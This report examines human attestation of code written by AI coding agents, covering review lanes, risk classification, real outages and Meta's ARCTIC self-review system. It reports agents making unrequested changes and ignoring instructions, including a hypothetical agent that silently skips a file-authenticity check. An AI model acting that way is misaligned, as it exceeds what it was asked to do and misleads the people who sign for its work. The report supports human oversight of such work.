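# Human attestation of software written by AI agents in safety-critical and regulated work

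## What a person attests to when an agent wrote the code

In human attestation of agent-written software, a named person signs a statement that they checked code an AI system produced, that it does what someone wanted, and that it is fit for release. The code may control an infusion pump or a car's brakes, or run a bank's ledger or a cloud service. Manufacturers in regulated industries have signed off on software for decades. The newer difficulty is that neither the signer nor anyone else at the company may have written any of the code.

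Engineers already commonly approve code that AI wrote. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, up from 50% the previous autumn. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software-delivery vendor JFrog, cites this alongside a Microsoft figure from a year earlier, 20% to 30% in some repositories, but warns that the two companies did not measure the same thing. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Robbes and colleagues, who found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of some 128,000 active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub in February 2026. Agents can work without leaving a trace, so the true share is probably higher.

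### From a request to a release

Earlier AI assistants completed a line or block of code as a programmer typed, whereas a coding agent takes on a whole task. Milanese and colleagues describe a coding agent as a large language model in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task counts as complete.

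The agent returns a change, which is a set of related edits, to the developer. It usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the shared codebase. The developer sees the lines added and removed (the "diff") and a description, which the agent may also have written.

That proposal must go through several steps before it reaches anyone who depends on the software. An automated system builds a runnable program from the source code and then runs the tests. One or more people review the change, someone approves it, and the platform merges it. A project can configure its main branch to block merges that lack an approval or a passing check. The release then packages the merged code, and the deployment installs it on the pumps or servers. In a small web service, a single click may start all of these steps. In a medical device, months of testing can separate the approval to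 merge from the approval to release, and a signer needs to know which approval they are giving.

A change to existing software deserves as much suspicion as new software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first production and distribution. These figures are old and cover only one industry.

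### Four claims behind one click

In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks a pump maker for a low-reservoir alarm. A product manager writes a specification requiring that the pump sound an alarm when less than 10 ml of fluid remains, and an agent implements it. The program builds, and in the tests the alarm sounds at 9.9 ml and stays silent at 10.1 ml. A reviewer compares the code with the requirement, finds that they match, and clicks "approve".

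The nurses wanted about half an hour's warning to fetch a new bag, but the requirement was for the alarm to sound when 10 ml remained. When the pump delivers 120 ml an hour, 10 ml lasts only five minutes. At 5 ml an hour it lasts two hours, so the alarm sounds long before anyone needs to act and the staff learn to ignore it. The code runs and meets the requirement exactly, but the requirement was wrong.

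The reviewer's click could have stood for any of four claims.

| Claim | What would support it | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | A successful build, automated tests, a trial run | True |
| The code meets its written requirement | Tests and reading, both traced to the requirement | True |
| The requirement captures what people wanted | Asking those people; trying the result in realistic use | False: the nurses needed a warning time and got a volume |
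| The result is safe to release | Study of the hazards, the surrounding system and the rollout | Nobody looked |

Regulated industries call parts of this *verification* and *validation*. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA uses *verification* for objective evidence that the output of a development phase meets that phase's specified requirements. *Validation* is confirmation that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses", and that the software can consistently fulfil its requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists a definition of validation that also depends on "a specific intended use". The pump's alarm would pass verification and fail validation. Many engineers use the two words interchangeably, as the FDA notes, and a team that does so can easily believe it has established both when it has established only one.

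Tests help least when the agent has misread the requirement. *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey's account from the software company Salesforce, describes a scenario in which an agent misreads an ambiguous requirement early on. Everything afterwards is consistent with the misreading, including the tests, so the build and tests pass and the reviewer approves. The FDA took a similar view of testing well before agents wrote code. Its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced only one section of the 2002 guidance, repeats the older warning that testing alone is often insufficient to show that software is fit for its intended use.

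Somebody therefore has to know what the user wanted, or ask. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Pandey gives a real example from Salesforce. On one feature, the agents answered nearly all their own questions from the existing code, and only one question reached a person: when a user disconnects a field from its data source, should the program clear the whole value or keep the part the user typed? Searching the codebase could not answer that. The team chose to clear everything, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification.

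The description attached to a change may not supply the intent either. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), by a team that built a review system at Meta, distinguishes a summary, which describes what changed, from an intent, which explains why. For example, "Added a 5-second timeout to the external API call" is a summary. The intent is to stop the application from hanging when an outside service fails to respond. A signer who has only the summary can check that the timeout exists but cannot judge whether five seconds is right or whether a timeout was the right fix.

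Maddila and colleagues call the gap between intent and output *drift*, which takes two forms. An agent may fail to follow instructions, by solving the wrong problem, ignoring a constraint or leaving something out. It may also make changes that nobody requested, even while completing the task correctly. Some of these changes are welcome, such as adding a missing safety check, but others are not. If the pump agent had also lengthened the time for which a nurse can silence the alarm, no test of the 10 ml rule would have caught it. Intent-to-output alignment therefore means that the output does everything the intent requires and nothing of consequence beyond that. People tend to check the first part because the requirement gives them a list to work from. To check the second, they have to go through what the agent changed.

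Whether the software is safe to release is a separate question. Suppose the pump maker corrects the requirement, and the alarm now sounds when half an hour of fluid remains at the current rate. The hospital updates its two hundred pumps over a month. During that month, the same tone means thirty minutes of fluid on one pump and 10 ml on the pump beside it. Even a flawless reading of the code would miss this. The FDA concedes in its 2002 guidance that "a developer cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It asks for a level of confidence before the product ships, with more effort where the hazard is greater. Two competent people could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough, which is a good reason to have a named person attest to the decision.

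### Review, approval and attestation

Review means examining a change and the evidence about it. Approval means deciding, with the authority to do so, to let the change go forward. Attestation means stating that one has checked specified things about a specified change and found them true, and being accountable for that statement.

The sequence comes from conformity assessment, the branch of standards work that deals with showing that products meet requirements. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), from the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as "issue of a statement, based on a decision following review", that something has fulfilled its specified requirements. ISO/IEC's later vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), has a separate entry for "decision".

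In software, a single button often covers all three, though any of them can happen without the others. An engineer can study a change for two hours and leave the decision to a colleague, and a manager can approve a change without opening it. An August 2026 article on the legal publishing site Mondaq says of AI oversight in general that an approval record may show that someone approved but not what information they had, whether they evaluated it independently, or why they accepted it. The article distinguishes between the control an organisation states in its policy, the mechanism that makes the control work, and the evidence that it worked in a given case. An approval click alone is weak evidence, but an attestation can be better, provided it names what the person checked.

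The standard definition covers only *specified* requirements, so a signer could truthfully attest that the pump alarm meets its specification even if the alarm doesn't help the nurses. If an organisation wants the signature to cover whether the requirement was right and whether release is safe, it has to write those claims into the statement. The Meta system, as Maddila and colleagues describe it, uses looser wording. The author of a change attests that it "is correct", which a reader could take to mean any of the four claims.

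The strength of an attestation also depends on who signs it. ISO/IEC distinguish first-party assessment, done by the product's provider, from third-party assessment, done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. A developer who attests to a change made by their own agent makes a first-party statement. According to Electropedia, the assurance an attestation conveys is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee, so any legal consequence has to come from a statute, a contract or a professional rule.

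"Attestation" has two meanings that are often confused, and NIST lists both. One is a statement that something fulfils its requirements. The other is a process in which a machine digitally signs a set of measurements held in hardware, and the party that requested them checks the signature. Software supply-chain tools use the word in a related way, for a machine-signed record of how a piece of software was made, from what and with which tools. In this report, such a record is called a *provenance record*, and "attestation" always means a person's statement.

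An agent's provenance record and a person's attestation both carry signatures, but the signatures establish different things. Kainan and Hershman, who propose a provenance format for agents, say that a valid signature on such a record establishes that a configured signer produced it and nobody has altered it since. It does not establish that the record is complete or that its contents are true. A rule engine can compare fields in the record, for example to check whether it lists a human reviewer, but this cannot determine whether a code change matched a requirement written in prose. A login in a "reviewer" field is also not a statement by the person who owns the login. The record can support an attester by showing which agent ran and what it did, but the attester still has to make the judgement.

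### Why agents strain the practice

Approval controls developed around the assumption that a change's author would remain available. Kainan and Hershman describe how a commit carries a person's name, and a reviewer can later ask that person what they did and why. Once an agent's session ends, the reviewer has no such author to ask. The developer who made the request is still available, but may know what the change is for and very little about how it works. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) points out that a contributor can now direct an agent to explore an unfamiliar codebase, alter many files, run the tests and open a plausible pull request in a fraction of the time a human author would need.

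Reviewers report treating AI-written changes differently from human-written ones. Of the developers surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% said they sometimes rely on the author's reasoning when a human wrote the change, while only 15.0% said they would trust AI output if the tests pass. The two options were worded differently, so the size of that gap is weak evidence. The share who would ask for clarification is better evidence. It fell from 70.9% for human-written changes to 50.0% for AI-written ones, presumably because the person who prompted the agent often cannot clarify. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 respondents (59.5%) described asking for things like a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner before they review. One of them does not treat a change as ready for review if no human can explain or maintain it. These are self-reports, and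 reviewers may be less strict under deadline.

Reviewers also get fewer warning signs from the code itself. A clumsy human change often looks clumsy, which prompts an experienced reviewer to slow down. Lahiri calls AI-generated code "plausible by construction", meaning that it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests despite subtle errors. Fluent code is therefore no longer even weak evidence that its author understood the problem.

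Lahiri at Microsoft Research, Maddila and colleagues at Meta, and Pandey at Salesforce all hold that agents produce changes faster than people can properly read them. Each also proposes a remedy and so has some reason to stress the problem, but the claim is hard to dispute because an agent's output can grow with computing power while a reviewer has only so many hours in a day. *The End of Code Review* (2026) advocates that people stop reading the code at all. Another option is for reviewers to spend hours on the changes that could hurt someone and minutes on the rest.

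Engineers informally call the two routes the heavy lane and the light lane. In the heavy lane, a qualified person, independent where the rules require it, checks the change against its requirements and documents the check. In the light lane, the change's author may do a quick check with automated help. Standards bodies and regulators grade software by the harm its failure could cause, using terms such as integrity level, safety class or risk class, and many of their schemes have more than two grades. The closest official match to the two lanes is the FDA's 2026 guidance, which uses what Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026) calls a binary risk classification. That guidance covers the software a manufacturer uses to make devices and run its quality system. The pump's own alarm code remains under the 2002 guidance, in which the effort rises with the hazard and no fixed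 line separates two lanes.

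## Deciding which changes need heavy review

An organisation has to choose between heavy and light review before anyone has read the change, because it is trying to save reading time. It therefore bases the choice on which files the change touches, what other software depends on them, how the release will reach users, and what happens to those users if the change is wrong. A reviewer who finds something worrying can still move a change to heavy review. But nobody looks that closely during light review, so a change sent there by mistake tends to stay there until the software fails.

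### What to ask about a change

How much review a change needs depends mostly on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose an agent at a bank lowers the minimum credit score for a loan, adds a date filter to the transaction list in the mobile app, and makes the build server retry a failed download. If the loan change is wrong, the bank lends to people who cannot repay. If the filter is wrong, a customer can't find a payment, and if the retry is wrong, some engineers wait. The size of the edit is a poor guide, since the loan change may be a single number and the retry logic fifty lines.

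A fault can also reach much further than the edit that caused it. Engineers call this reach the "blast radius" of a change. In July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, deleted a filter from the configuration of some routers while tidying up the files. Without the filter, a flood of routing information crashed the network's core routers within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator, the mobile and fixed networks shared one core, so both failed together, and so did emergency calls.

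The level of review should also depend on whether people can undo the damage a change might cause. Teams often justify light review by saying they can roll a change back, but the Rogers outage shows how this can turn out to be untrue. The company's engineers reached remote equipment through a management network that itself ran over the core network, so the crash locked them out. They had also made several changes in the same maintenance window and did not know which one to reverse. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rollback is useful only if people can do it while the system is broken. Even then, restoring the old code does not undo a payment that has left the bank or a dose that a pump has delivered.

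Some changes need a human decision on record, however harmless they look, because a law or regulatory policy covers them. For example, in its 2025 policy on AI, the Bank of Thailand expects human participation in a bank's strategic functions.

Scoring these answers and adding up the scores can hide the one answer that matters. A change that could irreversibly send money to the wrong account might score "medium" because it would affect only a handful of customers. Narrow reach and easy reversal are good reasons for lighter review when a fault would annoy someone, but much weaker reasons when it could kill someone.

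### Turning the questions into rules

Suppose the bank writes its answers down as rules. For each change, a program goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. The bank has added a middle lane, in which the author checks the change and a second person approves the release.

| Order | The change... | Lane | What the bank keeps on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alters a function on the register of critical functions, or has effects nobody can reverse | Heavy | Approval of the design, a documented check against the requirements, approval of the release |
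| 2 | reaches customers | Middle | The author's check, test results, a named person's approval of the release |
| 3 | is one the program cannot classify with confidence | Heavy | As for rule 1 |
| 4 | alters code that a critical function depends on | Heavy | As for rule 1 |
| 5 | matches none of the above | Light | The author's check, test results |

Lending decisions are on the register, so the loan change matches rule 1 and gets heavy review. The date filter is visible to customers, so it goes to the middle lane under rule 2. The retry logic matches none of the first four rules, so rule 5 applies. All three results look sensible, and a bank that tested its rules only on these examples would probably be satisfied.

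The order of the rules creates a fault, though. Suppose an agent changes a small library that rounds currency amounts. The library is not on the register, but the loan calculator uses it, so rule 4 sends the change to heavy review. If the agent also displays the rounded amount in the mobile app, the change becomes riskier because customers will see it. But rule 2 now applies before the program reaches rule 4, and the change drops to the middle lane. Rule 3 is meant for changes the program can't classify, but when such a change is to the app, rule 2 again applies first and sends it to the middle lane. A developer in a hurry could deliberately avoid heavy review by adding a trivial visible edit to a change.

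Moving rule 2 below rules 3 and 4 fixes both cases. A more reliable fix is to apply every rule to every change and use the strictest resulting lane. The order of the rules then doesn't matter, and a new rule can't accidentally weaken an older one.

Faults like this are easy to miss when reading the rules, but testing every combination of answers reveals them. Rules 1 to 4 each depend on a yes-or-no question, so there are 16 possible combinations, few enough to list on one page. In three of them, the original order puts a change in the middle lane when a later rule would have sent it to heavy review. The test should check that switching any answer from "no" to "yes" never moves a change to a lane with lighter review. A real scheme will have more questions, but a short script can still check all the combinations.

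Good rules can still misclassify a change if the program applying them relies on the agent's description of it, because an agent that misunderstood the task will also have misdescribed the result. The list of edited files and a map of which components call which are safer inputs because neither depends on the agent's account of its own work.

The argument for lanes is that they save reviewers' time, but the saving is easy to overstate. Ignoring the middle lane, if heavy review takes four hours and light review takes ten minutes, a hundred changes would take 400 hours if all of them got heavy review and 55 hours if only ten did. If 25 needed it, the total would be about 112 hours, twice as much. The review times and the shares of changes in this example are invented. A percentage of "speed preserved" calculated this way, before any team has used the lanes, depends on its assumptions and should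 not appear in a business case as a measured saving.

### Lighter review after a good record

Teams naturally want to relax the rules for a kind of change that has gone well many times, and Rogers had automated this. It deleted the filter in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. The company had rated the initial change "High" risk and subsequent ones "Medium", but its risk algorithm lowered the sixth phase to "Low" because earlier phases had succeeded. That rating meant the change did not need extra scrutiny, higher approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners conclude that a change of this type should have been rated high risk and tested in the laboratory first. The success of the earlier phases did not show that deleting the filter was safe, because none of them had involved deleting it.

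Something similar happened in Australia in September 2025, when the telecoms company Optus had its contractor, Nokia, upgrade 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades succeeded. Before the sixteenth, the engineers isolated the firewall as a precaution but did not divert the traffic that normally passed through it. Ordinary calls took another route, but for almost 14 hours about three quarters of the emergency calls from the affected regions failed. The job looked routine and had a good record, but Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the independent review that Optus's board commissioned, quotes the review's finding that none of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating it.

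The outage resulted in two deaths, Reuters reported (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*). In July 2026 the Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions. As far as the published accounts show, engineers made the Rogers and Optus changes without any coding agent. Deciding which changes need heavy review is the same problem whoever writes them, and agents will increase the number of changes to sort.

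A clean record is limited evidence that a type of change is safe, even when the changes are similar. Suppose the bank moves a type of change to lighter review after 20 clean releases. If one in twenty releases of that type goes wrong, there is still about a 36% chance of seeing 20 clean ones in a row. A clean record is also evidence only of how often a change fails, not of how much harm a failure would do.

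A bank that wants such a rule could reasonably add conditions to the count. The 20 releases should have used the same procedure now proposed, and enough time should have passed for slow faults to appear, such as an interest calculation that is wrong only at the end of a quarter. A named person should approve the move, and a single serious incident should reverse it. For functions on the critical register, there seems to be little reason to lower the lane at all, even with a good record.

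### Grading the component instead of the change

Standards for safety-critical software mostly assign integrity levels to components. For example, engineers study what could happen if a pump's alarm module failed and set the module's level accordingly. A later change to the module inherits that level.

Grading components has an advantage over sorting changes one at a time because engineers set the level early, from a study of the hazards, when no release is waiting on the decision. A developer facing a deadline can argue that a particular change is harmless, but would find it harder to argue that an entire alarm module is harmless.

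However, a component's grade does not show whether a particular edit is dangerous. Correcting the spelling in a comment and changing an alarm threshold are both edits to the alarm module, so they get the same grade. An edit to a component with a low grade can also disable one with a high grade. If the pump's screen software and its alarm share a processor, a new animation on the screen could delay the alarm. The screen's low grade would not help a reviewer find this problem, but asking what depends on the changed code would.

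The two approaches fit together if the component's grade sets a minimum level of review and the questions about the change can only raise it. The comment in the alarm module then still gets heavy review, which wastes some of a reviewer's time. That is reasonable where people could die, but harder to justify in a web service, where a team might exempt edits if an automated check shows that they leave the built program identical.

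### Sorting by who wrote it

A different approach is to base review on who wrote the change. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon responded to a run of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The article quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" to such changes. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

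Other companies may well consider a rule like this, whether or not Amazon ever had it. It is simple to apply, and a junior engineer is probably less likely to notice that an agent has misunderstood a system. But the rule would require senior review of a junior engineer's date filter while letting a senior engineer delete a routing filter alone. It also depends on people declaring that they used AI. An author's inexperience is a sensible reason to raise the lane for a particular change, but experience has little bearing on what happens if the change fails. Meta, which lets authors attest to some of their own agents' changes, also sets conditions on the change itself.

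### How changes end up in the wrong lane

A large change can be split into a series of small ones that each look harmless. At the bank, one change might add an optional setting to the loan calculator that nothing uses yet, a second might add a value for that setting to a file, and a third might switch the setting on. A program that judges each change separately could rate all three as minor, even though together they alter who gets a loan. This can happen without anyone intending it, since an agent may divide a task simply because small changes are easier to test.

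Small changes are good practice for other reasons. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) advises keeping AI-assisted maintenance changes small, covered by tests and reversible, especially when they affect security. Teams can keep that benefit by having people review the parts separately but choosing the review lane once, for the whole task. Rogers rated its upgrade as a whole as high risk, but then let the rating of the parts fall below that.

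Signs of a split change include several pull requests that trace back to one request or agent session, and new code that nothing calls. Reviewers also have reason to question a part rated lower than its parent project, or a change that nobody can reverse without also reversing two others.

Rules that rely on a list of critical functions can miss risky changes when the list is wrong or out of date. Optus's inventory of equipment classed the firewall as low risk, although emergency calls depended on it. Trade-press coverage on the telecoms site TelSoc describes a second misjudgement. Nokia, which was about to do the work, in effect set its own level of scrutiny by rating the upgrade as urgent and as having "no impact", so the upgrade skipped a deeper engineering review. It also avoided a senior board that examines risky changes, because nobody had flagged the firewall as high risk.

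The review blames a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the review doesn't explain why the two classifications made sense to the people who made them. This is a fair objection if the aim is to prevent a repeat. The low rating may have been about right for the usual procedure, which left the firewall in service, and become wrong once somebody decided to isolate it. If so, the register needed to record which operations on the firewall were dangerous, as well as how important the firewall was.

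Heavy review also might not have prevented the emergency calls from failing. Three Nokia engineers had already reviewed the chosen procedure, and none noticed that it lacked a step to divert traffic. Heavy review might have brought in someone who knew how emergency calls behave, or it might have added a fourth reviewer who also overlooked the missing step.

A register is probably out of date if its entries have no owner or no date of last review, or if the last edit predates a major redesign. A stronger test is to compare the register with a dependency map and look for components listed as minor that a critical service relies on. Any serious failure in a "low risk" component is also evidence that the register is out of date, and should lead somebody to check the entries around it.

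Configuration changes can cause large outages, yet many teams review code closely and only glance at settings, because a setting is just a value in a file. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, had two outages after configuration changes in late 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first, on 18 November, disrupted traffic for over two hours. The second, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Both times, the faulty settings spread to hundreds of data centres almost at once. Cloudflare already released software in stages, with checks at each stage and automatic rollback, and after the outages it decided to release configuration the same way. It says it has since finished the work that, by its own assessment, would have prevented both outages.

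A subtler example is a timer that Optus cut from 600 seconds to 10 before the outage. The timer controls how long a phone keeps trying to place an emergency call. Optus shortened it because certain Google phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call, and a shorter timer let them retry sooner. According to TelSoc, the change appears to have made phones less likely to switch successfully to another company's network during the outage. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 150 connected. Optus has since put the timer back to 600 seconds. A reviewer who considered only the Google phones would have approved the change. To see the danger, they would have had to ask what else the timer affected.

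A settings change deserves heavy review if it takes effect everywhere at once, or if it removes or loosens a filter, limit, timeout or permission. Reviewers should be more careful when a change is described as "clean up" or "remove unused", because the person or agent making it may not know what the old line was for. While tidying up, staff at Rogers removed the line that protected the core network.

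## Light review: the author checks the agent's work and attests

In the light lane, the person who asked the agent for a change usually also checks it. Many developers already work this way without any formal scheme. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub with 6,618 human-written ones. Of the pull requests that were merged, submitters themselves merged 77.51% of the agent-written ones and 57.63% of the human-written ones. The figures record only who merged, so a colleague may have read some of them first. Yoshioka and colleagues see a risk here and suggest that projects using agents require a third party's approval.

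Meta officially allows self-approval. Its ARCTIC system, which Maddila and colleagues described in July 2026, runs several automated checks on a change and shows the author the results. If the results are good enough, the author can attest that the change is correct and merge it before any colleague reviews it.

### From the conversation to the signature

Suppose a developer at the bank asks an agent to make the build server retry a failed download up to three times. The agent writes code that retries five times and logs each attempt. On a retry, the code also skips the check that the downloaded file is genuine. The build works, and the developer has a few hundred lines of unfamiliar code.

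ARCTIC starts by using a language model to infer the intent from the developer's conversation with the agent, any plan the agent wrote, linked documents such as task descriptions, and the title, summary and test plan of the change. The model is not given the code, because it could then describe what the agent built and present that as the goal. For the build server, the model should list two intents: builds should survive a dropped download, and the server should retry no more than three times.

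Even when the code is hidden, the agent's account can reach the model through the summary, which the agent may have written after finishing the work. If that summary mentions skipping the file check to save time, the model could mistake this for something the developer wanted.

Next, a second model reads the code, without the summary, the test plan or the record of the agent's session, and writes a numbered list of what the code does. Maddila and colleagues call this *backtranslation*. In the example, the model should list that the server retries up to five times, logs each attempt, and accepts a file on a retry without checking it. An author can read three lines like these much faster than a few hundred lines of code, so unrequested changes are easier to find. But the list is useful only if it is complete, and the published tests measure it only indirectly, through the drift score that depends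 on it.

A model produces that score by comparing the inferred intents with the list and rating the drift from 0 to 100. It checks both for instructions that weren't followed, such as retrying five times instead of three, and for unrequested changes, such as skipping the file check. The log messages are also unrequested but harmless, and the scoring rules penalise only additions that are risky or clearly out of scope.

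In *Wink*, an earlier Meta study, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 43,000 coding sessions. Agents failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of them and made unrequested changes in 6.62%. Claude Opus 4.5, the newer of the two models compared, did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both counts but still failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of its sessions. These figures describe sessions rather than submitted code, so developers may have corrected many of these problems before they submitted anything.

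ARCTIC's last check, Spotlight, looks for the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. A language model first proposes places to look. A second pass discards any proposal that fails one of five tests, such as whether the claim is right and whether a senior engineer would accept the comment. The author sees the few most serious findings, each with a reason. Meta steered Spotlight towards correctness, security and performance after studying what reviewers care about. Security accounted for 19.1% of the useful comments from human reviewers but only 2.0% of those from Meta's existing AI reviewer, which produced far more comments about style and good practice.

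When drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the author can attest that the change is correct and merge it through a short path. Otherwise, ARCTIC shows the author the gaps and sends the change to human reviewers. Maddila and colleagues do not say what drift score counts as low, although this threshold determines how much the author can approve alone.

### How well the checks performed in tests

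For the intent step, a member of the research team read the records of 121 AI-generated changes and wrote down the purpose of each. About 88% of the model's intents matched one on the researcher's list, and the model found about 88% of the intents on that list. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.86 out of 1. A cheaper version that used a single prompt scored 0.844.

The researcher worked from much the same records as the model, so the result suggests that the model interprets those records roughly as a careful colleague would. It does not suggest that the records captured what the developer wanted. The engineers who used the system gave more direct evidence of that, approving the inferred intent in 101 of their 112 ratings. But people skimming a plausible summary are more likely to notice a wrong item than a missing one. If the limit of three retries is missing from the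 list, the model has no basis for counting five retries as drift.

For the drift score, people rated 118 changes, and the model then rated them too. Maddila and colleagues chose these changes so that each band had at least 18.

| Band | Score | What it means | Changes in the test | Share the model placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0–10 | All intents met, no harmful additions | 24 | 83% |
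| Minor drift | 11–25 | All intents met, trivial deviations | 18 | 78% |
| Moderate drift | 26–50 | Some intents only partly met, or noticeable harmful additions | 20 | 35% |
| Significant drift | 51–75 | Only some intents met, or additions that bring substantial risk | 25 | 36% |
| Major drift | 76–100 | No intents met, or severe harm such as deleted functions | 31 | 84% |

The headline result is a weighted kappa of 0.907. Kappa measures how far two sets of ratings agree beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. This version penalises each miss by the square of its distance, so a model can score very well even if it is often one band out, as ARCTIC's was. It chose the exact band for only 64.4% of the changes, and for little more than a third of those with moderate or significant drift.

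If the model rates moderate drift as minor, the author may get to approve the change alone. Confusing significant drift with major drift does little harm, because a human reviewer should see both. The published precision and recall figures imply that the model put between 6 and 11 of the 76 changes with moderate or worse drift into the two lowest bands. If Meta counts those two bands as low drift, this check would miss about 8% to 14% of the changes it is meant to stop.

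Spotlight had the weakest results. Its test used 298 changes, of which 208 contained a real problem that a human reviewer had found and 90 were clean. On the problematic changes, Spotlight found about 10% of the known issues, compared with about 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer.

An author who attests after Spotlight finds nothing is relying on that result, but Spotlight found nothing in 42% of the problematic changes and about 62% of the clean ones. If one in ten changes of some kind has a problem, then at those rates, finding nothing lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to about 7%. The test also left out any issue that a reviewer could not have seen from the change alone. Optus's shorter emergency-call timer was probably a problem of that kind.

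### What happened when Meta used it

Meta introduced ARCTIC in stages in spring 2026, offering the full version to engineering teams that opted in. By late spring, 124 authors a week were opening the self-review page and 78 were completing an attestation. Of the changes they attested to, 76% merged by the short path.

Authors attested to only 37% of eligible changes. Maddila and colleagues call this a bottleneck, but some authors may have held back because they could not vouch for the code. Engineers elsewhere have similar doubts. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from that finding. An author who declines to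 sign for code they do not understand is using the system correctly, and a company that treats a low attestation rate as a fault could end up pressing people to sign.

Maddila and colleagues also tested whether seeing the drift score leads authors to improve their changes. They compared earlier and later versions of 193 changes whose purpose had stayed the same. Drift fell by about 15 points when the author had seen the score and about 9 points when the author had not, a difference of 5.76 points. Part of both falls is probably an artefact, because they kept only changes whose earlier version scored above 25, and a noisy score that starts high tends to be lower the second time.

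The difference between the groups is also weak evidence. Authors saw the score if they had chosen to use the new interface, and people who choose it may be more careful anyway. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 0.05, and a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the data gave 0.063. Showing authors the score may well help, but this study doesn't establish that it does.

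Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch. How much this means depends on how many changes there were, which they do not report. By the rule of three, after *n* changes without a defect, one can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This is because, if each change has a probability *p* of causing a defect, the chance that *n* changes cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

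For 500 changes, the limit is 0.6%. At that rate, a team that merges a thousand changes each week could have six defects among them. Lowering the limit to 0.17%, the share of ordinary changes that Meta's engineers revert, would require about 1,800 changes without a defect.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harm in medical research, recommends the same calculation and also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. At Meta, engineers reverted some of the self-reviewed changes, but nobody attributed a defect to any of them, so "defect" seems not to cover every reason for reverting a change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, and sometimes revert a change only as a precaution.

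Engineers reverted 0.33% of the self-reviewed changes, against 0.17% of ordinary ones. The gap could be due to chance, since a single revert among 300 changes would give a rate of 0.33%, and 300 ordinary changes would have about a 40% chance of including at least one revert. However, the self-reviewed changes should have been reverted less often than average, because ARCTIC had selected them for looking safe. Maddila and colleagues describe the higher rate as acceptable for an early system and conclude that authors can review their own agents' changes "without sacrificing quality". The figures are compatible with that conclusion but only weakly support it.

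Meta has much more data on RADAR, a separate system that Adams and colleagues describe. RADAR can merge some low-risk changes with no human review, and had merged more than 331,000 changes when they wrote. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The numbers are too large for chance to plausibly explain these differences. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, and such changes would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

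### What light review leaves out

ARCTIC would have passed the pump alarm because the code matched the 10 ml requirement. Its checks mainly address whether the code meets its written requirement, and they don't establish whether the requirement was right or the release is safe.

In light review, the author does all the judging. The advantage is that the author knows better than anyone what they asked for, but an author who misunderstood the problem when writing the request will probably still misunderstand it when signing. The automated checks cannot make up for this, since they test the work against the author's request. Heavy review adds a second, qualified person who can question the request as well as the result, and who records what they checked against the requirements and the known hazards.

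ARCTIC's own checks do not run the code, but authors can at least do so to find out what it does. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 125 respondents (62.5%) described checking AI-written changes more deeply, for example by running them locally or trying unusual inputs. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta now automates some of this work with a system that writes new tests for each change and runs them before the change merges. The tests are meant to fail, and each failure gives a concrete example of how the program's behaviour has changed.

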